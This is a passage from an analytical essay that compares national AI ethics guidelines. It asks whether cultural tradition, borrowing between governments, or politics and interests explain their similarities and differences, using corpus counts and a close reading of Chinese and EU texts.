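Younas (2025) goes further in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, arguing that cultures develop shared values by engaging with each other, rather than by negotiating between finished moral systems. The resulting principles therefore come from many cultures. Fairness, for instance, might draw on Western ideas of rights, Confucian harmony and Islamic ideas of divine justice.

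Younas's evidence comes from Linking AI Principles, a database of more than 100 AI ethics frameworks. He finds ten themes that recur across cultures, including fairness, privacy, safety and human dignity. But he did not count how often each theme appears or compare countries, and he describes the list as "our own interpretive reading" of the project's keywords. Such a reading can suggest that Confucians and Muslims might both see their values in the word "fairness", but it can't show that either group influenced the word's inclusion in the frameworks.

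The G7 and OECD records are better evidence of joint authorship than anything in the database, but they show authorship by governments rather than cultures. Takaichi's ministry, for example, spoke for Japan's communications policy. Younas's stronger claim would need evidence that a delegate argued for a principle, or changed its wording, on the basis of a tradition.

### Officials and societies

The fifty-odd experts in the OECD's group could agree on a text even if their societies did not share its principles. The group consisted mostly of officials, academics and company representatives, with a few trade unionists and campaigners. No member represented a religious organisation or an African or South Asian government. *Lost in Translation* (2026), an interview study, found that people from different cultural contexts understood bias, privacy, fairness and transparency in different ways.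 Such interviews need careful interpretation because participants can oversimplify cultures. One said that in the West "the individual is everything", the kind of simplification that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues blame for distrust.

This is a good objection to the claim that similar documents prove a worldwide moral consensus, but it is much weaker against the claim that borrowing explains the similarity. Officials write the documents, so agreement among officials is enough to make them similar, whatever the public thinks. This would also explain the gap Gal found between official policy and popular attitudes.

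Coeckelbergh wants a global AI ethics that people can accept as their own, so agreement among officials is not enough for him. People usually respond to cultural differences by appealing to human rights, as UNESCO does in its recommendation on AI. Coeckelbergh finds this inadequate because Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda and some cultures may not give individual rights such a central place. Appealing to dignity doesn't settle much either, since people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

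He is more sympathetic to the pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who hold that cultures can find common ground through continuing dialogue and still interpret it differently. Japan's part in the history gives this reply some support, since nobody imposed dignity or privacy on the Japanese ministry that proposed them to the G7. But governments that had no delegate in the OECD's group have more reason to complain of imposition, because they could only respond to a text that others had drafted.

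Coeckelbergh doubts that open dialogue can get far while governments treat AI as a contest between nations, and he suspects that the main obstacles are geopolitical. He also considers whether rival states might accept a few minimal rules for AI without agreeing on morality. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people would accept a government because they would be worse off without one, and states might accept common rules for the same reason.

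## The view that political systems and interests explain the differences

Borrowing can explain why AI policies resemble each other, but some policies differ. *The Linguistic Nature of Normative Judgment in AI Ethics*, a university thesis, compares policies on AI counselling. Some American states restrict it to protect students from deception and unproven claims about therapy. The Chinese government permits and encourages it under supervision, because the country is severely short of human counsellors. The thesis adds that the Chinese policy is consistent with the Confucian duty of a benevolent government to promote people's welfare. This is true, but the shortage would explain the policy without any Confucian influence. A Confucian could also have defended a ban, since a benevolent ruler might want to protect people from fraudulent therapy.

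People who hold the third view think that political systems, industrial policy, demography and law produce most national differences, and that officials or commentators add the tradition afterwards as a justification. These are separate claims. Politics could explain a document that nobody ever justified by tradition, and showing that a tradition is only a justification requires evidence that people appealed to it after they had made the decision.

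Plausible political causes are easy to find. A one-party government has an obvious reason to leave protection from the state out of its AI principles, whatever philosophy its citizens grew up with. Coeckelbergh notes that China emphasises social stability and control alongside innovation, while the United States and the EU talk about human rights as part of their competition with China. Law can also limit the options. According to LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024), ASEAN has no right to pass laws, so its guide leaves the specifics to companies and local regulators. Risse also points to power, arguing in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights* that regulation can serve human rights only if the regulator can enforce rules on the main AI developers. A government that can't do this has less reason to write binding rules.

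### Culture as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong explains how someone can use culture as an excuse to ignore an ethical value. For example, a government that wants to use AI to watch its citizens may claim that the local culture does not value privacy, so the citizens lose nothing they care about. Or it may claim that the local culture holds a conflicting value, such as the belief that state intervention is good, and that this value justifies the surveillance.

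Researchers can check the claim that a culture lacks a value. ABC's *Why do the Chinese seem more willing to give up their privacy* reports that the chief executive of Baidu, a Chinese search company, said Chinese people are willing to trade privacy for convenience. His company has an interest in this being true. The article also cites a survey in which three in four Chinese citizens worried about AI's threat to their privacy. But Sixth Tone's *Chinese Consumers Most Willing to Trade Privacy for Convenience* reports a survey that supports his claim.

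Both surveys could be right, because people can dislike giving apps their personal information and still do it. Chinese apps usually require more of it than many Western ones. ABC describes a man who avoided paying for food by phone until one day he forgot to bring cash. The 2019 app ban suggests that Chinese officials don't regard privacy as a foreign value either, and Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes them as receptive to public concern about privacy.

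An obvious response to cultural excuses is that human rights apply everywhere. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) recommends human rights as a baseline that people in many cultures already recognise, and Smuha defends them against the charge that they are too Western and too individualistic. Wong thinks this response is incomplete because human rights may be hard to apply directly in non-Western countries with different values, and people who rely on them have not explained what role culture should have, or why it should have none. Without such an explanation, insisting that privacy is a universal right only repeats what the other side denies.

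Wong wants to keep the human rights approach rather than let culture decide the matter, but he would make cultural values an essential part of that approach. He thinks it is philosophically incomplete without them and that they would help it work in practice. It is less clear how to do this in detail. His later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025), outlines some possible responses but leaves questions open.

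Wong's argument therefore supports only part of the third view. It gives us good reason to be suspicious when officials cite culture to defend something that benefits them. But Wong thinks cultural differences are real, and a self-serving claim can still be true. The ASEAN guide, for example, advises companies to take countries' cultural differences into account. A company could follow this advice by treating religious users with more respect, but a government could also use it to dismiss complaints about surveillance.

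### The "Asian values" debate

Politicians made similar appeals to culture in the 1990s. The most prominent was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister. EPPC's *Not Decadent Beyond Repair* groups him with the diplomats Bilahari Kausikan and Kishore Mahbubani as the "Singapore School". The three argued that Asian traditions put family and social order before the individual, so Western ideas of rights and democracy suit Asia poorly. At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, Singapore's foreign minister warned that universal human rights could do harm if people used them to deny real diversity. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman went further, saying that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own."

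Kim Dae-jung, a South Korean opposition politician who became president in 1998, answered Lee in *Is Culture Destiny?* (1994), calling his view of Asian culture unsupportable and self-serving. Lee had claimed that East Asian governments leave to families what families do best, but Kim pointed out that Singapore regulated even chewing gum. Kim also found democratic ideas in Asian traditions. The Confucian philosopher Mencius taught, almost two thousand years before John Locke, that people may overthrow a king who governs badly. Tonghak, a Korean religion, taught that "man is heaven", and its ideas helped inspire a peasant revolt in 1894. Kim concluded that authoritarian rulers, not cultural heritage, were the biggest obstacle to democracy in Asia.

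The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave a broader answer in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997). He quoted Confucius's advice on how to serve a prince, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him," and noted that Confucius approved of a son who covers up his father's theft of a sheep. Loyalty to family can therefore conflict with obedience to the state, though advocates of Asian values like to list the two together. Sen added that Confucianism is only one of Asia's traditions. The Buddhist emperor Ashoka called for tolerance of all sects in India in the third century BCE, and the Muslim emperor Akbar let people change their religion in the 1590s, when the Inquisition was active in Europe. Sen also noted that freedom for everyone is a fairly recent idea in the West. Aristotle, for example, valued freedom but excluded women and slaves.

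Kim and Sen, like Lee, chose the passages that helped them. Mencius justified rebellion, which is very different from holding elections, and Kim conceded that Europeans were the first to build effective electoral democracy. But Kim and Sen did not need to show that Asian traditions are mainly democratic. If Lee and Kim could use the same heritage to argue for opposite kinds of government, we can predict little about what a government will write about AI from knowing that its country is Confucian. Something else has to explain which parts of the heritage officials choose.

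In the Carnegie Council's workshop summary *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), the Japanese legal scholar Yasuaki Onuma pointed out that the sovereign nation-state is as modern as human rights. Rulers who accept the state but reject the rights are therefore choosing the parts of modernity that suit them rather than defending a tradition against it.

### How Japan acquired a robot tradition

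People in democracies also use tradition to justify what they want to do. The historian Eric Hobsbawm used the term "invented tradition" for a recent practice or idea that people present as ancient. In *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, Šabanović (2014) applies this idea to the belief that robots have a natural place in Japanese culture. She spent four months at a government research institute in Japan in 2005 and interviewed 25 researchers at sixteen other laboratories.

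One of her examples is the *karakuri* dolls, mechanical figures from the Edo period (1600–1867). The 2005 World Expo in Aichi displayed them at the entrance to its Robot Pavilion as ancestors of modern robots. But the dolls had fallen into relative obscurity before the 1960s, when they resurfaced as evidence against the claim that Japan's technology depended on foreign inventions. Popular Japanese images of robots in the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad.

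The Expo also fitted the government's industrial policy, since Japan's economy ministry planned to make "partner robots" a major growth industry. More than 22 million people visited the Expo, where robots cleaned, gave directions and looked after children.

Researchers had their own reasons to connect robots with tradition. One group built a humanoid robot called HRP-2 in two years and spent six years looking unsuccessfully for a commercial use. They also taught it a folk dance, which gave them a manageable technical problem, and a group of country hotels offered to buy it as an attraction. The designer of PARO, a robot seal for elderly people, described it as a continuation of the crafts of his hometown, and each PARO comes with a birth certificate naming the town. But its parts come from around the world, and it was partly developed at MIT and the University of Zurich.

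Japan's ageing population gave the state another reason to promote robots. Berthin notes in *Touch Future x ROBOT* that the state saw them as possible carers. A researcher told Šabanović that Japan needed workers but that bringing in foreigners made people nervous. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson argues, according to a Japan Society review of one of her books, that robots tend to embody the priorities of the state and companies. Zhang (2023), in *How Does Culture Travel?*, includes consumers among the people who gave social robots a cultural lineage.

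Šabanović's evidence concerns the promotion and design of robots, so it can't show directly why a committee chose a principle for AI. Her interviewees may also have talked more about Japanese culture because she was a foreigner, though she found the same themes in their publications and daily work. Still, her findings are a good reason to be careful when someone explains a Japanese AI document by Shinto, because they may be repeating a story that officials and roboticists had an interest in telling.

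### How tradition can work through politics

Defenders of the cultural view can accept most of this evidence but deny that politics and tradition are separate causes. The legal scholar Abdullahi An-Na'im argued in a paper for the Carnegie Council workshop that every system of rights has a cultural basis. Thailand's law against insulting the monarch is an example of an institution that carries a tradition. The Thai writer Sulak Sivaraksa attributed the law to a reverence for the king that ranks above free speech. If Thai officials required chatbots to obey this law, it would be odd to explain the requirement by the law but not by the reverence. The law also protects powerful people, so reverence may not be the whole explanation.

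Interests also leave governments with choices. A country that is short of carers can admit immigrants, pay carers more or build robots, so Japan's ageing population doesn't by itself explain why officials were so interested in robots. Šabanović connects the preference for robots over immigrants to a wish to preserve Japan's supposed cultural homogeneity. This is a cultural explanation, but it seems to involve nationalism more than Shinto.

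Officials may also share some values with the public. The political scientist Donald Emmerson used the 1990 World Values Survey to compare China, India, Japan and South Korea with eighteen Western countries. He tentatively concluded that the Asian respondents gave somewhat more priority to order and somewhat less to participation and freedom. But respondents may not have admitted to views that could get them into trouble. Critics at a workshop also objected to making people rank free speech against fighting rising prices, because they thought people need to speak up to resist high prices.

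Finally, a tradition that people revive for political reasons can still affect what they write. Šabanović uses the term "repeated assembly" for a process in which people adapt cultural ideas to new purposes and the results then change the culture. "Harmony" in Chinese AI ethics may be an example. Nesta finds that most of the ethical issues in China's use of AI in public services, other than harmony, are not unique to China. Even if officials chose the word because it suits a government that dislikes dissent, Confucianism had made it familiar. The effect seems small so far, since Nesta also reports that harmony has not moved from discussion to a more practical role.

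This is a good reply to anyone who thinks tradition never matters. But those who claim that tradition explains a difference between two documents must also give reason to think that a government with the same institutions and interests, but a different heritage, would have written a different text.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views can each be right about different documents or different parts of the same document, but they lead us to expect different findings on five points.

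| Evidence | If traditions shape the documents | If governments share a stock of principles | If politics and interests explain the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of principles | Countries with the same heritage choose similar principles, even when their political systems differ | Most countries choose the same principles, especially those that use the same international texts | Choices vary with political system and economic interests |
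| Meanings of shared words | Drafters explain the words in ways that fit their tradition | Drafters borrow the explanations along with the words | Meanings differ most where power or money is at stake, such as whether privacy limits the state |
| Drafting records | Drafters argue from a tradition before they settle the text | Drafters cite and copy foreign texts | Ministries and companies press for changes, and appeals to tradition come late |
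| Legal form | Countries with the same heritage prefer similar forms, and change them slowly | Governments may copy each other's laws, but shared principles alone don't determine legal form | Governments change the form when their aims or their power to enforce rules change |
| Countries that share a heritage | Their documents have specific features in common that other countries' documents lack | Their documents are no more alike than those of other countries using the same sources | Their documents differ where their political systems or interests differ |

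Counts of how often guidelines mention a value are the easiest evidence to collect, but they often fit more than one explanation. If Chinese and Korean guidelines both emphasised the common good, the cause could be Confucianism or a text that both governments had read. Drafting records could help distinguish between these explanations.

Comparing countries that share a heritage is a better way to separate tradition from politics. The evidence for the cultural view would be much stronger if documents from democracies with a Confucian heritage shared a specific feature with China's that European and OECD texts lack.

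## What guideline counts show about regional difference

If traditions affect which principles drafters choose, documents from countries with different traditions should list different principles. Researchers can check this across many documents with a guideline corpus study. They collect a set of AI guidelines (the corpus), label every passage that states a principle with a code such as "privacy", and count how many documents contain each code. They sometimes also compare groups of documents, such as those from Asia and Europe.

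The results depend a lot on the codes, which some researchers create as they read and others choose beforehand. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes a review of 47 guidelines in which Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters looked for four principles they had picked in advance: fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. This is a reasonable way to learn how guidelines treat those four principles, but it can't show whether drafters in some country care more about a fifth.

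Researchers also have to decide whether to count documents or words. Counting documents gives a one-page list the same weight as a long report, while counting words gives more weight to repetitive documents.

### A common core

For the best-known count, from 2019, Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents by searching Google and existing lists of guidelines and following up references until 23 April that year. One researcher attached 3,457 codes to the documents, 1,180 of which concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then grouped those 1,180 codes into the eleven principles that Jecker and Nakazawa later divided between the West and Japan.

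| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explainability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Inclusion, equality, diversity, redress |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | Safety, security, prevention of harm |
| Responsibility | 60 | Accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | Personal information |
| Beneficence | 41 | Well-being, peace, common good |
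| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, choice, empowerment |
| Trust | 28 | Trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | Environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | Dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | Social security, cohesion |

No principle appears in all 84 documents, but the first few come close. Later reviews found a similar core. Fjeld, Achten and colleagues (2020), as summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, sorted 36 documents into eight themes: privacy, accountability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, human control of technology, professional responsibility, and the promotion of human values. Franzke (2022) reviewed 70 guidelines and found that transparency, privacy and accountability dominated. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), a team based largely in Brazil, identified 17 principles in 200 guidelines. The totals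 (eleven, eight and seventeen) may differ because some researchers used finer categories than others, so they don't show that drafters added or dropped principles between reviews.

These reviews are now rather old, and most of the documents they cover predate generative AI. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin searched for national AI strategies in 205 states, found 95 published by the end of 2025, and coded 74 of them. Seventy-one of the 74 support AI research, and 68 call for ethical AI use. The strategies differ more on human rights goals, public participation, and principles such as diversity and inclusion.

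"Ethical AI use" is such a broad code that a count of 68 out of 74 is not very surprising. Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of the countries' regional bodies. African Union members, whose religious traditions vary widely, matched their regional strategy most closely. EU members matched theirs on regulation and economic goals but diverged on human-centric principles. This is some evidence against the cultural view, since one would expect a shared Enlightenment heritage to produce agreement on those principles. But a strategy is mainly a plan for research and industry, and some EU governments may have left principles out because the EU had already published a set.

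### Whose documents researchers count

A corpus can show regional differences only if it contains enough documents from each region. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 20 documents from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom, six from EU institutions and four from Japan. Germany, France and Finland had three each, and the Netherlands two. Ten other countries, including South Korea, India and Singapore, had one each. The remaining 19 came from international groups or from issuers without a clear country. No document came from China or from any individual country in Africa or South America.

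Language is part of the reason. Jobin and colleagues used English search terms and accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so an Asian document could enter the corpus only if it existed in one of those languages. Such documents are probably not typical, because a government that translates its principles usually wants foreigners to read them. One of the four Japanese documents is titled "Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions". The corpus is therefore likely to exaggerate how much Asian documents resemble Western ones.

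Other collections have the same problem. Ziesche notes that AlgorithmWatch's inventory contained 167 guidelines in 2020, including 15 from Asia and one from Africa. Adding or removing one Asian document can change a percentage for Asia by about seven points, and a percentage for Africa would not be worth calculating from a single document.

Most corpora also mix government texts with those of companies and campaigners. Only two of the twenty American documents in the 2019 review came from the federal government, while nearly half came from technology companies such as Microsoft, Intel and IBM. Japan's four came from a professional society, a minister's advisory board, a communications ministry conference and Sony. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a count in which companies mentioned privacy and security much less than other issuers, while governments mentioned them most. So if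 American guidelines turned out to mention privacy less often than Japanese ones, the reason might be that a larger share of them came from companies.

### Comparing continents

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, tried to compare continents directly. They inspected more than 350 reports and websites, kept 100 from 2016 to 2022, and searched the principles in them for word stems such as "Transparen" and "Fair". They found 521 occurrences of 33 keywords in 29 countries. The United States had 167, China 27, Japan 25 and South Korea 19.

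Tidjon and Khomh found that transparency was the most widespread principle in Europe and Asia, the two continents with the most countries in their sample. It appeared in thirteen European countries and all eight Asian ones. The continents seem to differ on the second most widespread principle. In Europe it was fairness, which appeared in nine countries there but only four in Asia. In Asia it was accountability, which appeared in seven countries.

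The difference may come from the sample and the keywords rather than from a European concern with individual rights and an Asian concern with social duties. Japan is not among the four Asian countries listed under fairness, although its government's 2019 principles have a heading called "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". Either that document was not in the sample or the search missed it. China is the only Asian country not listed under accountability, but Tidjon and Khomh list it under "responsibility", which they treat as a separate principle. Jobin and colleagues treat the two as one, and under their coding all eight Asian countries would have the principle.

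The African results show that coding can also hide a difference. All six African keywords appear to come from one document, by the South African think tank Research ICT Africa. Its most distinctively African recommendation is to "define African values for AI and align AI frameworks with such values". None of the 33 keywords fits this, so Tidjon and Khomh's summary of South Africa's principles leaves it out. The summary lists fairness, inclusiveness, safety, privacy, responsibility and human rights, which makes it look like other countries' lists. "Safety" probably comes from a recommendation to introduce "safeguards", because the search accepted any word containing "safe".

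### Looking for what is missing

Roche, Lewis and Wall (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, looked for what guidelines leave out. They used the same 84 documents as Jobin and colleagues, replacing a few that had moved or had newer versions. They searched for eight groups of terms about sustainability and poorer countries, such as "Global South", "developing countries" and "Africa". They found none of these terms in 55% of the documents. Ten documents mentioned Africa, and five used "Global South" or a related term.

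They also found "sustainable" or a related word in 28 documents, whereas Jobin and colleagues had coded sustainability as a principle in only 14. The replaced documents may explain some of the gap, but a keyword search also counts documents that mention sustainability without making it a principle.

Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, using 463 documents from a Council of Europe database that covered 55 countries and 15 languages. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany supplied 149 of the documents, and the EU, the Council of Europe and the United Nations another 124. The researchers searched for eleven groups of terms this time, and a third of the documents contained none of them. "Global South" and its related terms appeared in 5.4% of the documents.

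Roche, Wall and Lewis take this as confirmation that Western liberal ethics dominates writing on AI. They may well be right, but their search terms can't show it, because nearly all of them are place names or phrases about poverty and development. Ubuntu is the only ethical tradition among the terms, and it was counted together with every other mention of Africa, so the totals don't show how often it appeared. They did not search for Confucianism, Buddhism, Shinto or Islam. A Kantian guideline could mention developing countries more often than a Confucian guideline from Beijing.

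### Five documents compared

The table below gives the headings of five official lists as a small example of how much depends on coding. The Korean headings are from August 2026, as translated in Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles*.

The coding rule has four parts:

1. Read only the headings of the principles, not the text under them.
2. Give a heading one code for each topic it names. "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency" therefore gets three.
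3. Treat a heading with no counterpart in another document as a topic of its own.
4. To get the overlap of two documents, divide the number of topics they share by the number that appear in either.

| Topic | Japan 2019 | China 2019 | EU 2019 | Korea 2026 | OECD 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Human-centric | – | Human agency and oversight | Human-centricity | Human-centred values and fairness |
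| Fairness and inclusion | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Fairness and justice; inclusion and sharing | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness and inclusiveness | Human-centred values and fairness |
| Privacy | Privacy protection | Respect for privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy protection | – |
| Safety and security | Ensuring security | Safety and controllability | Technical robustness and safety | Safety; reliability | Robustness, security and safety |
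| Transparency | Fairness, accountability and transparency | – | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Accountability | Fairness, accountability and transparency | Shared responsibility | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Well-being and sustainability | – | – | Societal and environmental well-being | – | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
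| No counterpart | Education/literacy; fair competition; innovation | Harmony and friendship; open collaboration; agile governance | – | – | – |

Japan's list has nine topics and China's has seven. They share four (fairness, privacy, safety and accountability), so twelve different topics appear in one or both lists. Their overlap is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. The same calculation for every pair gives these results:

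| | China | EU | Korea | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | 4/12 = 33% | 6/10 = 60% | 6/9 = 67% | 5/10 = 50% |
| **China** | | 4/10 = 40% | 4/9 = 44% | 3/10 = 30% |
| **EU** | | | 6/7 = 86% | 6/7 = 86% |
| **Korea** | | | | 5/7 = 71% |

The three East Asian lists overlap less with each other (48% on average) than with the EU list (62%). Korea's list is much closer to the EU's than to China's. All six headings without a counterpart come from Japan and China, which gives some support to the idea that these two countries chose differently. But fair competition, innovation, open collaboration and agile governance look more like industrial policy or administration than religion. "Harmony and friendship" is the only one of the six with an obvious link to a tradition.

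Three of these headings could reasonably get different codes. Ziesche translates the Chinese heading as "harmony and human-friendly", which sounds like human-centredness. But harmony could also go under well-being, much as Jobin and colleagues put peace and the common good under beneficence. "Fair competition" is about markets, but a search for the stem "Fair", like the one Tidjon and Khomh ran, would count it as fairness.

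Education is harder to assign to a category. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff made public awareness and education a separate category and marked it in eight of 22 guidelines. Jobin and colleagues have no such category, but they mention ways of informing or educating people under justice, responsibility, autonomy and trust. In the text from Japan's Cabinet Office, education could reasonably be counted under fairness, because the text calls for equal access to education so that AI does not create new disparities.

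| Coding | Japan–China | Japan–Korea | China–Korea | Japan–EU | China–EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 67% | 44% | 60% | 40% |
| Harmony as human-centredness | 45% | 67% | 63% | 60% | 56% |
| Harmony as well-being | 33% | 67% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Fair competition as fairness | 36% | 75% | 44% | 67% | 40% |
| Education as fairness | 36% | 75% | 44% | 67% | 40% |
| All three, with harmony as human-centredness | 56% | 86% | 63% | 75% | 56% |

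Three coding decisions, each about a single heading, raise the overlap between Japan's and China's lists from 33% to 56%. Coding "harmony" as human-centredness makes China's list closer to Korea's (63% overlap) than to the EU's (56%), while coding it as well-being makes China's list closer to the EU's (56%) than to Korea's (44%). Changing the code for this one word can therefore produce a figure that supports or undermines the claim that there is an East Asian approach to AI.

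Reading only a document's headings can also miss topics it covers. Tidjon and Khomh conclude that the OECD and G20 principles leave out privacy, but the G20 text mentions it under human-centred values. With privacy added, the OECD's list covers the same seven topics as the EU's. Korea's ministries put three values above their seven principles: human dignity, the common good of society and sustainability. If we count dignity as human-centredness and the other two as well-being, Korea's list covers the same seven topics too.

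In every recoding, Korea's list is at least as close to the EU's as to Japan's, and closer to the EU's than to China's. Any influence Confucianism had on the Korean document did not lead the ministries to choose the same topics as China's committee.

### From choices to causes

Counts are therefore good evidence against the simple claim that countries with a common heritage choose similar principles and other countries choose different ones. They are also good evidence that most issuers share a core set of principles, at least among documents researchers can find in European languages.

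The causes of these choices are much harder to establish. In the original coding, the overlap with the OECD's list is 71% for Korea, 50% for Japan and 30% for China. We would expect this order if governments borrow, because Korean and Japanese members sat in the OECD's expert group and no Chinese member did. But Korea and Japan are also democracies and China is not, so political systems would explain the order equally well. Korea's ministries also wrote their list seven years after the others, which gave them more time to borrow and more recent problems to address.

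A larger corpus would help only a little. Few countries have a Confucian heritage, and they differ in political system, wealth and membership of international bodies. Even a perfect count of their governments' documents would leave too few cases to separate the effects of these factors. Adding company guidelines would make the sample larger, but Sony's principles are poor evidence of why a Japanese ministry wrote what it did.

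Percentages can make a political or cultural explanation look more precise than it is. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025) analyses documents published between 2017 and 2024 by the EU, the United States, China and the engineering association IEEE. Binding legislation makes up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents, and Du relates the differences between the four to their social and political contexts. Du may be right, but some of the wording would differ even if the governments agreed about AI, because the documents include a European statute, an American executive order and a Chinese development plan, which serve different purposes.

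Counting citations instead of principles gets a little closer to causes, because a citation shows that a writer at least knew of a text. For example, some of the Chinese academics in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* cite the EU Ethics Guidelines. But we can't tell from a citation whether Chinese writers who adopt a European word also adopt its meaning.

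## Whether Chinese and European documents mean the same by the same words

According to Fung and Etienne, fairness, transparency and privacy mean different things in China's Governance Principles and the EU Ethics Guidelines. They explain the differences partly by "harmony", which appears in the Chinese committee's first heading but in none of the EU's. Much of their evidence is about wording, so it is important to check it in the original languages, Chinese for the committee's principles and English for the EU expert group's guidelines.

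### Softer verbs

Two of Fung and Etienne's examples are about how strict the drafters were. The Europeans wrote that AI "must be fair", while the Chinese committee apparently asked developers to eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible". The Europeans required transparent processes, while the committee asked developers to "continuously improve" transparency. Fung and Etienne conclude that the Europeans were laying down Kantian rules and the Chinese were describing an ideal to work towards.

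The words "as much as possible" are not in the Chinese original. Fung and Etienne took them from the English version on China Daily's website, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The committee wrote 消除偏见和歧视, "eliminate bias and discrimination", and a Stanford University project translated it that way in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The committee did soften some demands, such as in its next principle, where it asked people to "strive" (努力) to eliminate the digital divide. The European experts asked developers to remove discriminatory bias from data "where possible", so their text is softer on this point.

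China Daily's translation is also sometimes stricter than the original. The committee wrote that it opposed (反对) the illegal collection of personal information, but the translation says this is "strictly prohibited". Differences between the verbs in English therefore partly reflect translators' choices.

The Chinese and European documents differ on how soon AI should be transparent. The Chinese committee wanted to "continuously improve" transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and to make AI systems auditable and traceable "gradually". The European experts wrote that processes need to be transparent now. They were less strict about explaining decisions, which they required only "to the extent possible", but they thought people should be able to demand an explanation when an AI system significantly affects their lives. The committee mentioned a right to know about risks,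 but no right to an explanation.

The difference between a list of principles and a statute better explains the softer verb than a Confucian preference for ideals over rules does, because Chinese law is strict on the same point. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in August 2021, requires anyone who uses personal information to make automated decisions to ensure that the process is transparent and the results are fair. People can demand an explanation of a decision that has a major effect on their rights, and can refuse one made by automated means alone. China's heritage did not change between the 2019 principles and the 2021 law.

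Other short lists of principles also use soft verbs. The OECD, whose members are mostly European, asks those who develop and operate AI to "commit to" transparency. The EU guidelines are as voluntary as the Chinese principles, but the expert group wrote them as requirements with a checklist so that companies could test products against them. *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in the AI policy database AGORA, describes the Chinese principles as "aspirational", which seems right.

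### Fairness to whom

Fung and Etienne also contrast who or what the drafters wanted to treat fairly. The Europeans wrote about individuals from particular groups, such as women, ethnic minorities and people with disabilities, while the Chinese committee wrote about upgrading all industries and narrowing the gaps between regions.

However, the committee put industries and regions under its third principle, inclusion and sharing. Its fairness principle covers protecting stakeholders' rights and interests, promoting equal opportunities, and eliminating bias from data, algorithms and products. The European experts would probably have agreed with all of this, but they also named groups at risk and included in fairness the ability to contest a decision and seek redress, neither of which the Chinese principle does.

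The language about regions and industries resembles Communist Party policy much more than Confucius. The third principle calls for green, coordinated and shared development, which are three of the five "development concepts" the Party adopted in 2015. The idea of balancing interests is older. In a 2005 speech to senior officials, President Hu Jintao described social fairness partly as taking account of the interests of different regions, sectors and groups. He also cited Mao Zedong's 1957 policy for resolving conflicts between city and countryside and between the state, the collective and the individual.

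China and Europe both care about poor regions. A defender of the cultural view could cite the *Analects*, where Confucius tells rulers to worry less about poverty than about uneven distribution. But the EU's treaties also commit it to reducing disparities between regions, and it spends a large part of its budget on this, though Europeans did not think the subject belonged in a guide to AI ethics.

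The drafters also differed, more subtly, in how they proposed to help disadvantaged people. The Chinese committee wanted to improve these people's ability to adapt, while the European experts wanted designers to make systems that people of any age or ability could use. The Chinese approach could reflect the Confucian emphasis on education or a government that wants everyone to adopt AI quickly, and the text fits both explanations.

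### Privacy and the state

Neither the European nor the Chinese privacy principle names whom it protects people from, despite the claim that European drafters protected people from companies and the state, while Chinese drafters protected them only from companies and criminals. The Chinese committee wrote that people have a right to know and to choose, called for limits on the collection and use of personal information, and opposed theft, leaks and "other illegal" uses. Its objection to "illegal" uses doesn't cover anything the law allows the police to do.

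Fung and Etienne are still right about the two documents as a whole. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European experts warned that both public and private bodies could use AI to identify and track people, and that public authorities could use it to score citizens. The Chinese committee gave no such warning in 2019. But in September 2021 it published the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, which also cover people who make AI policy and supervise its use. The norms forbid the improper use of power to infringe people's rights, including privacy.

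Fung and Etienne wrote too early to consider the Personal Information Protection Law, which shows even more clearly that Chinese privacy rules place some limits on the state. Article 33 applies the law to state organs. Article 34 requires them to stay within their legal powers and to handle no more personal information than their duties require. Article 35 requires them to notify the people concerned, unless the law requires secrecy or notifying people would impede the organs' work.

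These limits are weak, though. State organs do not need consent for what their legal duties require, and an official can easily argue that notice would impede an investigation. A company that seriously breaks the law risks a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover, whereas a state organ that breaks it is ordered by a superior body or a data protection department to correct the problem, and the officials responsible may face discipline.

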